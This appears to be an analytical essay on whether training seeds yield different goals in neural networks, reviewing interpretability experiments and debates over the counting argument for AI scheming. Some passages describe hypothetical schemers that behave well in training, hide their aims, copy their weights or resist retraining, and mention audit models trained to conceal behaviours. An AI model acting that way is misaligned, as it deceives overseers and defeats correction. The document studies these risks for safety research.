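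The second task is closer to a seed study, because its 79 networks differed essentially only in the seed. They turned statements into questions, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first-auxiliary rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

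Here the sign was a head that concentrated on the main clause's auxiliary, and 59 networks had one. Of these, 76 per cent favoured the main-clause rule, and those networks made up 85 per cent of all that favoured it. So about 45 of the 59 networks with the head favoured the rule, against 8 of the 20 without it. The head is clearly informative, but predicting each network's rule from it would be right for about 72 per cent of the networks, while guessing "main clause" every time would be right for 67 per cent.

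For the bracket task, Li and colleagues also made predictions about networks they had set aside. Each score below is the chance that a network that follows the nesting rule ranks above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information used | New networks, settings seen before | New networks, settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a head tracks violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
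| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| The training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If researchers have already seen networks with the same settings, they can predict which rule a network follows better from its settings than from its heads. But the settings can't explain why two seeds that share them differ, and the heads can help explain this. In every setting where multi-layer networks varied widely, those without the head typically followed the nesting rule much less than those with it.

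### Why a sign of the rule need not be its cause

Li and colleagues then disabled attention by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. If the heads that tracked violations were carrying out the nesting rule, this change should have made the networks follow it less.

That happened with one type of head, which always gave violations the most attention. A more common type attended to violations if the string ended on one, and to the other positions if it didn't. The presence of these heads predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule. But disabling attention in networks whose heads behaved this way on unfamiliar strings made those networks follow the rule more, so the heads had been suppressing it.

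Asthma inhalers show a similar reversal. People who carry them have more asthma attacks than people who don't, but taking the inhalers away would make the attacks worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In the question task, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing. The researchers present their result as proof that such a reversal can happen, but don't claim that it is common.

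The experiment also shows that tests on familiar data can be misleading. Disabling attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The small reduction may be due to backup mechanisms in the networks. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24).

None of this matters much to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. On the reductionist view of goals, there might even be nothing to discover beyond predictions that cover enough situations. A realist would want to know whether the internal feature produces the behaviour.

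On either view, a rule for labelling brackets isn't a goal, and neither are the BERT copies' shortcuts. Finding a goal would mean predicting which outcome an agent will bring about, including when that requires actions it has never needed before.

### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable, and planning ahead helps. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game through reinforcement learning. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure.

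The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs. For each square on the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that the chosen layer held for that square and had 160 adjustable weights, so it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that used the board instead of the agent's activations.

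Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes came to match its later moves more closely. The agent seemed to be using the time to improve its plan.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. A linear probe has a vector *w* for each possible answer, and adding that vector to the activations *g* for a square pushes the agent towards representing that answer:

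$$g' = g + w$$

The experiment used levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The ranges below cover the network's three layers.

| What the edit redirected | Success with the probes' vectors | Success with random vectors |
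|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is much better causal evidence than the bracket experiment provides. The researchers changed a representation and the agent's behaviour changed as they had predicted, over a whole sequence of moves.

But the edits changed only how the agent solved the level, and an agent can change its route without changing its goal. The researchers also had to choose which squares to edit in each level, as we would expect if they were editing a plan rather than a goal. By Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria, the result is good evidence that the agent's choices depend on where its actions lead, but it provides little evidence about what the agent's goal is. Bush and colleagues mostly studied one trained agent, so their result doesn't show whether another seed would plan differently.

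Language models plan ahead too. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that turns activations into readable text. In one example, the text showed that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit" before writing the word. A model whose goal was to please the reader could make the same plan as one whose goal was to get a high score.

### A language model that picks up useless keys

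*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, combines behavioural tests with probes. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family as gpt-oss-120b, was given a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square, moving one step at a time.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless, and the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. It made few bad moves, but 75 per cent of them took it towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. With about 100 runs, luck is unlikely to explain so large a departure from 50 per cent, although the model might have taken that route slightly more often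 even without the key.

The researchers suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interferes with the task in the prompt. If so, the key would be a cue for a heuristic rather than something the model wants. They could test this by telling the model that it loses points for picking up a key. If two seeds differed in how often they collected keys, a seed study might report a difference in goals when the seeds differed only in how strong this association was.

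The maps of the grid that the probes decoded from the model had about 70 per cent of the squares right and usually placed the goal within two squares of its real position. Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's wrong moves against these maps. On average, 58 per cent of those moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Many moves that seemed not to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about location.

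The same comparison could help with Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, whose preferences are hard to separate from their perception. But it needs some caution, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes fit a slightly different map by chance. Across grid sizes, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (87 per cent against 83), probably because the probes blurred the positions.

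A map that shows the goal square is not evidence that the model is trying to reach it. The text gave the square's location, and a model trying to avoid the square would need the same map.

The probes also found short plans. Just before the model moved, the probes identified its next action 66 per cent of the time. They predicted its first five actions correctly in 7 per cent of cases from activations recorded before it began reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. But editing the activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers edited every layer at once. Arghal and colleagues say they have not established a causal link between these representations and the model's behaviour.

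### Can a probe find a goal in the weights?

Rajcic and Søgaard think the whole search is misconceived. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, but neither kind did better than chance.

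They explain this by multiple realizability, the idea that very different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. If every network carries out a task in its own way, there may be no common sign of the task for a probe to find. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, but accept that the failure may be due to the kind of probe they used.

The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if networks trained on the two tasks behave differently, the difference must be in their weights, even though the probes failed to extract it.

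Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight, *w*, and then by another, *v*. Suppose that task A requires it to return its input unchanged and task B requires it to reverse the sign. Each task has two equally good solutions among weights of 1 and −1:

| Task | *w* | *v* | *v* × *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If training finds the solutions equally often, *w* is positive in half the networks for each task, and so is *v*. Neither weight alone identifies the task, nor does any linear probe on the two, but their product always does.

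Larger networks have many more equivalent solutions. We can put the units in a hidden layer in any order without changing what the network does, as long as their connections move with them. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. If two layers are linear, with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂, any invertible matrix *M* gives another equivalent network:

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2M^{-1})(MW_1)$$

If Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had hidden layers, multiplying the layers together would have removed this variation and might well have revealed the task. Running the networks on a few examples would probably have revealed it too.

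The Sokoban and grid-world probes were each applied to a single network, so the problem did not arise. It would arise in a seed study, where a probe trained on one seed may fail on another only because the units are in a different order. Researchers should therefore train a separate probe for each seed. Some of the BERT copies are linearly connected, which suggests that copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may be easier to compare.

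Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that goals are too vague to measure. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. But a seed study can often ask a coarser question, such as whether one mouse goes for the cheese and another for the corner. We can answer that without knowing exactly what the first mouse wants from the cheese.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an agent's goal depends partly on its surroundings. An astronaut who sets out for the Evening Star is on her way to Venus whether or not she knows it. On this view, a probe could show that two maze agents recognise the yellow line by different colours, but not whether they have different goals. We may not need to decide whether their goals differ if we only want to know where each agent will go next.

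### Many attention patterns, one behaviour

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives better evidence for multiple realizability in transformers. It studies networks that learn to continue strings with several types of bracket. It proves that a certain kind of two-layer transformer can predict perfectly at any length only if matching brackets cancel out, so that a completed pair has no effect on later predictions. Many attention patterns allow this, including equal attention to every position.

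Training produces this variety in practice. Wen and colleagues trained networks from 40 sets of starting weights, and all of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy on strings like those in training. The researchers compared the networks' attention patterns on one string by adding up the squared differences. The average difference between two networks was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether they received information about position, which is almost as large as the 2.85 for patterns generated at random. When the researchers restricted what the first layer could pass on, the average difference fell to 0.24, so how much the seed affects the mechanism depends on the network's design.

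They also proved that two large transformers can share an identical weight matrix and still compute different functions. So different attention patterns are weak evidence that two seeds follow different rules, and one shared component is weak evidence that they follow the same rule.

This is compatible with Li and colleagues' predictions. About a third of the networks that favoured nesting had no head that tracked violations, as we would expect if networks can learn to nest in several ways. The head is a useful sign of nesting but isn't necessary for it. Wen and colleagues object only to methods that examine one part of a network at a time. All the perfect solutions of this kind share an internal property, the cancelling of matching brackets, but it depends on how several parts work together. Researchers who compare the goals of two seeds may also have to look for properties that involve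 several parts.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test whether interpretability works by planting something in a model and asking an auditor to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. An AI agent investigated these models with different sets of tools.

Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that use only the model's answers. The most effective tools used other language models to produce a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that performed well by themselves did not make the investigator more successful.

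The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and models that were better trained not to confess were harder to audit. It is therefore hard to say how well the same tools would detect a goal that arose by chance in one seed, since nobody would have planted it. Hidden behaviours also don't necessarily involve goals.

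Some of the largest interpretability teams have become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Methods that translate activations into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses them in monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

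Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. If he is right, the search for goals should become easier, but researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still not know what outcome the neurons produce together.

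A seed study only needs to find what makes two agents head for different things, which doesn't require a complete explanation of either agent. Researchers can combine the methods above to look for this cause.

### A protocol for comparing seeds

The following protocol combines methods from the studies above, none of which carried out all of it. Suppose researchers train 100 maze agents to reach a yellow line, using the same mazes and changing only the starting weights. When the agents are then given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, some go to the line and others go to the gem. This might suggest that the agents have different goals, and the researchers want to know whether they do.

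1. **Screen for ability.** They put each agent in mazes with only a green line, then in mazes with only a yellow gem. They keep the agents that reach both objects about as quickly as they reached the yellow line in training.
2. **Find a sign of the choice.** They take 60 of the remaining agents and record which object each one prefers. They then look for an internal feature, measured only in training mazes, that separates the two groups. It might be how strongly an agent's activations depend on the green part of the picture.
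3. **Predict.** They apply this sign, without further changes, to agents whose preferences they haven't tested, and write down the predictions.
4. **Run targeted tests.** They offer these agents the choice from many starting points, block the shortest route, and finally make the preferred object worthless.
5. **Intervene.** They look for activations that vary with the agent's destination, edit them, and check whether the agent goes to the other object in mazes that they did not use to design the edit.

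The predictions have to beat a simple guess. If 40 agents remain for the third step and half prefer each object, guessing would get 20 right on average, and 26 or more about 4 per cent of the time. If most of the agents prefer the gem, the researchers should compare their score with the score from always answering "gem". With the question-forming networks, this kind of comparison made an impressive figure much less impressive.

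A successful prediction wouldn't show that the feature was a goal, or even that it affected the choice. The intervention has to do that, and the researchers must distinguish a change of goal from a change of perception or plan:

| What the edit changes | Objects on the decoded map | Where the agent goes | The same edit in a new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | One disappears or looks like something else | Perhaps to the other object | Causes the same mistake |
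| Plan | Stay the same | To the same object by another route | Usually fails, because the route is different |
| Goal | Stay the same | To the other object | Works, and the agent finds its own way |

The last row describes something Bush and colleagues did not attempt with their edits. If one edit made an agent that preferred the line go to the gem in every new maze, take detours to reach it and stop pursuing it once it became worthless, we could reasonably say the edit had changed the agent's goal. If agents that naturally preferred the gem had activations like the edited ones, that would be good evidence that their goal differed from that of the agents that preferred the line. This comparison would need a separate probe for each agent, because the same feature may involve different units in different agents.

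The researchers should also try random edits of the same size, since random vectors redirected the Sokoban agent in up to a third of cases. If an edit fails, they shouldn't conclude that the agent has no goal. They may have edited the wrong activations, or the agent may have a backup mechanism like the ones Li and colleagues suspect in their networks.

The protocol's second step would be the hardest to apply to scheming, because it needs a group of models whose choices researchers have already seen. A schemer still waiting for its opportunity would look well-behaved in those records, so researchers would mislabel it when they searched for the sign.

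## Do different mechanisms behind the same training behaviour support the counting argument?

Different mechanisms support one step of the counting argument, but not the steps most in doubt. If networks trained in the same way solve a task by different internal computations, we can't infer from good behaviour in training what produces it, and scheming is one possible cause. But the argument also depends on how many of the alternatives are schemers and how likely training is to produce each alternative. A variety of mechanisms is poor evidence about the number of schemers, and some seed results are evidence against all the alternatives being equally likely.

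### Four claims in one argument

The argument that schemers are likely because so many goals lead to scheming combines four claims:

1. Many solutions fit the training.
2. The solutions differ in their goals.
3. Goals that lead to scheming take up a large share of the solutions.
4. Training picks solutions roughly in proportion to their share.

A seed study can compare the networks' mechanisms, their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, or both.

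| | Seeds behave alike out of distribution | Seeds behave differently out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | Training seems to favour one solution, which counts against an even choice among many | The comparison of mechanisms probably missed something |
| Different mechanisms | Many solutions fit, but nothing suggests that their goals differ | Many solutions fit, and their goals may differ |

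In Wen and colleagues' bracket task, two perfect solutions can use different attention patterns but agree on every string, so counting them separately does not add to the network's possible behaviours.

Two networks with exactly the same mechanism can't behave differently on the same input, because a network's computation determines its output. But researchers usually compare only part of a mechanism, and networks that share that part can still behave differently. For example, two of Tartaglini and colleagues' image models might rank pairs of objects by similarity in the same way but put the cutoff between "same" and "different" in different places.

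The BERT copies and the maze agents seem to differ in both their internal mechanisms and their behaviour. Only this combination gives us a reason to suspect different goals, though the cause may instead be a heuristic or a missing ability. None of the four combinations shows what share of the solutions are schemers. To estimate that share, researchers would have to recognise a schemer when a seed produced one.

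### Why good behaviour leaves the motive open

The case that different mechanisms support the counting argument is easiest to see in Alex Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which concerns motives directly. Mallen starts from the premise that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations lead to well-rewarded actions. A motive therefore tends to last if it leads the model to act in ways that strengthen that motive.

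Mallen's example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Mallen draws a diagram of what causes what, from the agent's actions through reward to its influence in deployment, when people put it to use. Three kinds of motive do as well as possible in this diagram:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, influence in deployment or something closely tied to them, for its own sake.
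- Schemers want something that influence in deployment would help to bring about, such as a world full of paperclips, so they seek influence as a means.
- Kludges combine narrower motives and rules, such as one for passing tests and another for pleasing the reward model, which together earn full reward.

A developer who saw only the training record could not tell schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges apart. Mallen expects schemers to seek long-term power in deployment, and fitness-seekers to keep responding to whatever gets a model rewarded or kept. A kludge might behave much as it did in training or quite differently, depending on its parts.

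If Mallen is right, many solutions with different goals fit the training. But this is an argument about which motives could survive training, not a finding about trained models. The three kinds of model also behave only roughly alike. Developers sometimes make a model a credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward should accept, while one that wants influence should refuse, because accepting would lead the developers to retrain it. A schemer might also risk its influence by copying its weights to another computer, or lose it by mistaking a test for a real opportunity.

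The motives developers intend can earn slightly less reward than all three. If some tests are wrong, a model that aims only to write correct code will fail them and lose reward. That seems to strengthen the case for worry, but Mallen doesn't expect training to push models to the highest possible reward. Many current models probably finish training without trying some tricks that would have increased their reward.

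To predict which motive training will actually produce, Mallen adds what he calls implicit priors, which cover everything apart from how well the behaviour scores. The number of possible goals is only one of them:

| Consideration | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possible goals | Schemers over fitness-seekers | Very many long-term goals lead to scheming |
| Simplicity | Schemers and fitness-seekers over kludges | One general motive may need fewer parameters than many narrow ones |
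| Speed | Kludges over fitness-seekers, and both over schemers | They need less reasoning before each action |
| Disuse | Fitness-seekers over schemers | A schemer may only ever pursue reward in training, so its other tendencies may fade |
| Prominence | Intended motives | Human text and the developers' own descriptions make them familiar to the model |

Mallen doesn't say how much weight to give each consideration. Someone could agree that there are vastly more possible schemers than fitness-seekers and still expect training to produce fitness-seekers, because they think speed and disuse outweigh the count.

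### One list, three answers

The probability of scheming that we get from a counting argument depends on what we count. Suppose researchers knew all twelve mechanisms that fit some training task. Out of distribution, ten act as intended, one follows a proxy goal and one schemes. The probability of scheming is one in twelve if we weight each mechanism equally, but one in three if we weight each kind of behaviour equally.

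| What we count | Share that schemes |
|---|---|
| Mechanisms | 1 in 12, or about 8% |
| Types of behaviour out of distribution (intended, proxy, scheming) | 1 in 3, or about 33% |
| Parameter volume | 0.1% |

Parameter volume is the proportion of weight settings that implement a mechanism, out of all the settings that fit the training. The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, like the others, but a mechanism could easily be one of twelve on a list and still take up very little of the volume. The networks and the training procedure are the same in every row, so at most one of the three answers can be right. Saying that training picks solutions "by share" leaves out the most important part, which is what the shares are of.

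Suppose the researchers find that one of the ten well-behaved mechanisms comes in twenty versions that behave identically. The list would then have 31 entries, and scheming's share of the mechanisms would fall from 8 to 3 per cent, even though training would produce a schemer exactly as often as before. Mechanisms that behave the same out of distribution increase the count without adding goals, and in this case they make scheming look less likely.

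If the scheming mechanism could serve any of ten long-term goals and we listed each goal separately, the share of schemers would instead rise to 10 of 21 entries. This is closer to the counting argument, which relies on the variety of goals a schemer could have. But listing the goals separately gives no reason to think that training would produce the scheming mechanism ten times as often.

The important question is how often training produces each kind of model, and researchers can measure this by training with many seeds, if they can recognise the kinds. If one run in twelve produced a schemer, a study of 100 seeds would have only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including none. If one run in a thousand did, the study would have about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one. So a seed study could show that a way of counting was badly wrong.

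For simpler rules, models trained from different seeds have already learned the same rule. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes a classifier that always went by colour rather than shape. If the two were equally likely, the chance of twenty seeds all learning colour would be about one in a million. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin in every seed, and all the BERT copies made the same mistake on passive sentences. Training evidently doesn't give equal probability to every rule a person might write down.

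The result of training might still depend on parameter volume, if colour detectors take up nearly all of that volume. Regularity across seeds is not reassuring in itself, since the CoinRun agents regularly pursued the wrong target. If training strongly favoured scheming, different seeds would regularly produce that too.

### A parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope attack the counting argument by using the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they set out a parody that runs:

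- Premise: a network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples.
- Premise: a network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.
- Conclusion: more possible networks overfit than generalise, so we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

They apply this to an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

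$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992} \approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

A function chosen uniformly at random from this collection would answer about one new question in 20,000 correctly, but real networks learn to add. The argument also implies that larger networks do worse on new examples because they can represent more functions, but wider networks usually do better.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Belrose and Pope describe work by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. The networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5 per cent. Many bad solutions therefore fit the training data, but normal training avoids them.

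Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, under which we give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a 50 per cent chance. A die lands on each face equally often only because its makers designed it to, and even a die will almost never come to rest on a corner, although "on a corner" is a valid description of a position.

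Belrose and Pope consider limiting the principle of indifference to variables that explain others. We could then spread our belief evenly over goals but not over behaviours, so the parody would no longer undermine the counting argument. But this would require goals to explain behaviour, which Belrose and Pope reject. They conclude that we should assign spontaneous scheming a probability of perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

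The parody works against anyone who counts functions and treats them as equally likely. It works less well against Carlsmith, who never endorsed the strict form of the argument. But Belrose and Pope say it works equally well against the hazy form, because there are also "lots of ways" to overfit.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith accepts that his reasoning would have given overfitting a substantial probability, but he doesn't think that would have been foolish before anyone had run the experiment. He extends his story about Bob, who had dinner at an unknown restaurant in a city with many Chinese restaurants and few Mexican ones. In the extension, we learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf, although the city has ten cinemas for every golf course. A guess based on the number of venues would have been wrong about the afternoon, but we would still know very little about where he had dinner.

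Carlsmith says that the evidence about overfitting is relevant to scheming only if we can identify a property that training prefers and schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but some people think schemers are simpler, because they can have very simple goals. Consistency between training and testing doesn't obviously exclude schemers either, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

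Belrose and Pope do suggest such a property. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. They add that scheming takes a chain of reasoning, which might be hard to fit into a deep network if, as they believe, deep networks work like collections of shallower ones. These points are more useful than the parody because they concern what training favours. But they are less certain for models that can reason at length in words before acting, because these models don't have to fit the whole chain into one pass through the network. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence of this kind would matter much more than the count.

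### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger objects to counting functions, and instead counts programs, or settings of a network's weights. Many settings compute the same function, so functions that can be computed in more ways get more of the probability. These tend to be the simple ones.

Programs written as strings of ones and zeros show why. If a function needs only the first *k* digits of a string to be fixed, the remaining digits can be anything, so the share of strings that compute it is

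$$2^{-k}$$

Memorising 992 sums takes about 14,000 binary digits, because each answer is one of 19,999 possible numbers. If a procedure for addition takes 1,000 binary digits, programs that add are about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ times as common as programs that memorise. A count of programs then predicts that the network will learn to add, so the parody no longer works.

Steven Byrnes, a commenter on the essay, uses this to defend the counting argument. He argues that a helpful model must have one particular goal, while a schemer can have whatever goal the unused digits encode, because nearly any goal gives it a reason to answer correctly in training. Byrnes regards the count and the preference for simplicity as two ways of stating the same thing.

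Whether schemers come out ahead depends on two unknown lengths. Let *g* be the number of extra digits needed to give a capable model the intended goal, and *m* the number needed to make it a schemer with some goal or other. Then

$$\frac{\text{schemers}}{\text{models with the intended goal}} = 2^{\,g-m}$$

If *g* is 20 and *m* is 10, schemers are about a thousand times as common, and if the values are swapped, they are about a thousand times as rare. Byrnes thinks that *m* should be small, because the argument concerns powerful systems that can already plan and deceive. But a model that can deceive isn't necessarily disposed to, and a familiar goal like helpfulness may take few extra digits in a model that has read a lot about it. A count of digits also leaves out computation. Byrnes accepts that deception takes more of it, because the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story.

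Zack Davis, another commenter, asks what counting contributes once we weight goals by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the bias is close to 60 per cent. Davis applies this reasoning to CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of the levels, astronomically many strange rules would have fitted the full set, but the agents learned to go for the coin.

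Oliver Habryka replies that weighting is just counting done properly, and that under every reasonable weighting he can think of, most of the weight still falls on goals people wouldn't want. He may be right, but the argument then depends on how goals are weighted. Belrose says the claim that more parameter settings lead to scheming is a substantial empirical one and could easily be false. Using theories of very wide networks, researchers can calculate how much weight a network gives to different functions before training, but Belrose had seen no counting argument that used these theories. Hubinger likes that approach but says it is hard to get from such low-level calculations to something like deception.

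In the invented example, this dispute is over whether scheming takes up 0.1 per cent of the volume or much more, and we couldn't settle it by finding a thirteenth mechanism.

### When the route through training matters

Hubinger makes the argument twice, once for low path dependence, where early accidents in training hardly affect the final model, and once for high path dependence. He treats these as the ends of a range and argues that deceptive alignment is the likely default.

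For low path dependence, he cites an experiment in which a network learning arithmetic failed on new problems for a long time, then settled on the exact algorithm. He also cites research by Mingard and colleagues, who compared ordinary training with drawing random weights until a network did well. The two methods found particular solutions with similar probabilities. This is the best support for the claim that a solution's share of the possibilities determines how likely training is to find it, as long as that share is measured by parameter volume.

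Besides the BERT copies, his evidence for high path dependence includes reinforcement learning, where one run can succeed and another that differs only in its seed can learn almost nothing. The reinforcement learning example mostly concerns ability, and is little evidence of whether successful runs have different goals.

He compares models that do well in training to people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God, Martin Luther because he wants to do what it asks, and Blaise Pascal because he fears punishment. There is only one Jesus, but there are several Luthers, since one can understand the same text in equivalent ways. There are a vast number of Pascals, since someone who follows the Bible out of fear can care about anything else.

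This count matters most if path dependence is low. If path dependence is high, Hubinger looks instead at how many changes a network must undergo to become each kind of model and how much each change improves its performance. A rare kind of model could then be the usual result because the changes that lead to it are easy.

So disagreement between seeds is ambiguous evidence for the counting argument. If seeds differ because each is like an independent random draw, the frequency of each solution estimates the share that the argument needs. If they differ because chance events early in training lead them to different solutions, the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to which ones they reach. In that case, the disagreement would support the claim that many solutions fit the training data but undermine the claim that training reaches each in proportion to its share. To tell which explanation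 is right, researchers could compare how often trained networks reach each solution with how often random draws do.

Both effects probably occur. In Brown and Young's maze agents, path dependence was modest, and the most salient features of objects largely determined how goals generalised. At the other extreme, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained the small language model Qwen3.5-2B with 60 seeds and let it choose its own reward after each answer. The runs used the same prompts in the same order, but each seed produced a somewhat different model. One wrote of its love for the universe, another wrote like a party loyalist, and another kept writing that its work deserved full marks.

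Zhong's seeds did not behave alike in training, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that training does not determine a model's character. Each model set its own scores, so a small early difference changed all later rewards. A post on *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this sort of process "rich-get-richer", because a strategy a model happens to try early gets reinforced and then crowds out others. This can also happen with an ordinary reward, but a self-chosen reward makes it much easier.

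### Which traits spread

Recent work on reinforcement learning tries to replace the count with measurements of what training strengthens. In Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, the main tool is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. Here a trait is any property of a model's answers that researchers can score, and the population consists of the answers the model might give:

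$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

*T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is an answer's score for it, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. The last term covers changes in the scores themselves and is zero if the trait is visible in the text of the answer.

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers mention the grader, and a training step makes each of these answers 1.5 times as likely. The share of answers with this trait then rises to 15 per cent, and the covariance is 0.05. If no answer had the trait, the covariance would be zero and the trait couldn't spread, however many versions of it were possible.

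Training can make a trait more common even if the trait itself earns no reward. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. Following suggestions had coincided with answering correctly during training, so it became more common too.

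Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separately measures each pressure that makes a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it in several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

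A simpler model in *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. If a model reasons about reward with probability *p* on some task, its expected reward is

$$J = pS + (1-p)L$$

where *S* is its average reward when it reasons that way and *L* is its average reward when it doesn't. If *p* starts very low, the model seldom gets the benefit of a high *S*, and meanwhile it may learn tricks specific to the task that raise *L* and remove the advantage. But if reasoning about reward carries over to other tasks and the tricks don't, every new task strengthens the same habit. With enough variety, reward-seeking can win even from a very low starting point.

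In this account, a trait's success depends on how common it is at the start, how much reward it earns and how far it carries over, not directly on the number of goals that could lie behind it. If a reward-seeker and a schemer give exactly the same answers in training, selection can't favour either, and the outcome depends on their starting frequencies and on drawbacks such as extra reasoning. Large language models begin reinforcement learning with habits learned from human text, which are unlikely to be spread evenly over possible goals. This weakens one possible defence of the counting argument, that the number of goals determines the starting frequencies.

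Current models seem to fit this picture fairly well. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* finds the misbehaviour of current models still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like fitness-seeking. If models from different training runs converge on one kind of motive, the goals that training produces aren't random. The convergence is not universal, since vigji found no rise in reward-seeking in Olmo 3. It also doesn't rule out schemers, which would seek reward in training too.

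### How far a seed result should move us

We can put the value of a seed study in numbers. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent probability to the hypothesis that schemers are common among the capable models a training procedure can produce. Researchers then find that seeds diverge out of distribution. If this had a probability of 0.9 where schemers are common and 0.8 where they are rare, Bayes' rule gives

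$$P(\text{common}\mid\text{divergence}) = \frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.8} = \frac{0.09}{0.81} \approx 0.11$$

The probability rises only from 10 to about 11 per cent, because divergence was likely either way. Classifiers and maze agents diverge even though neither has anything to do with scheming.

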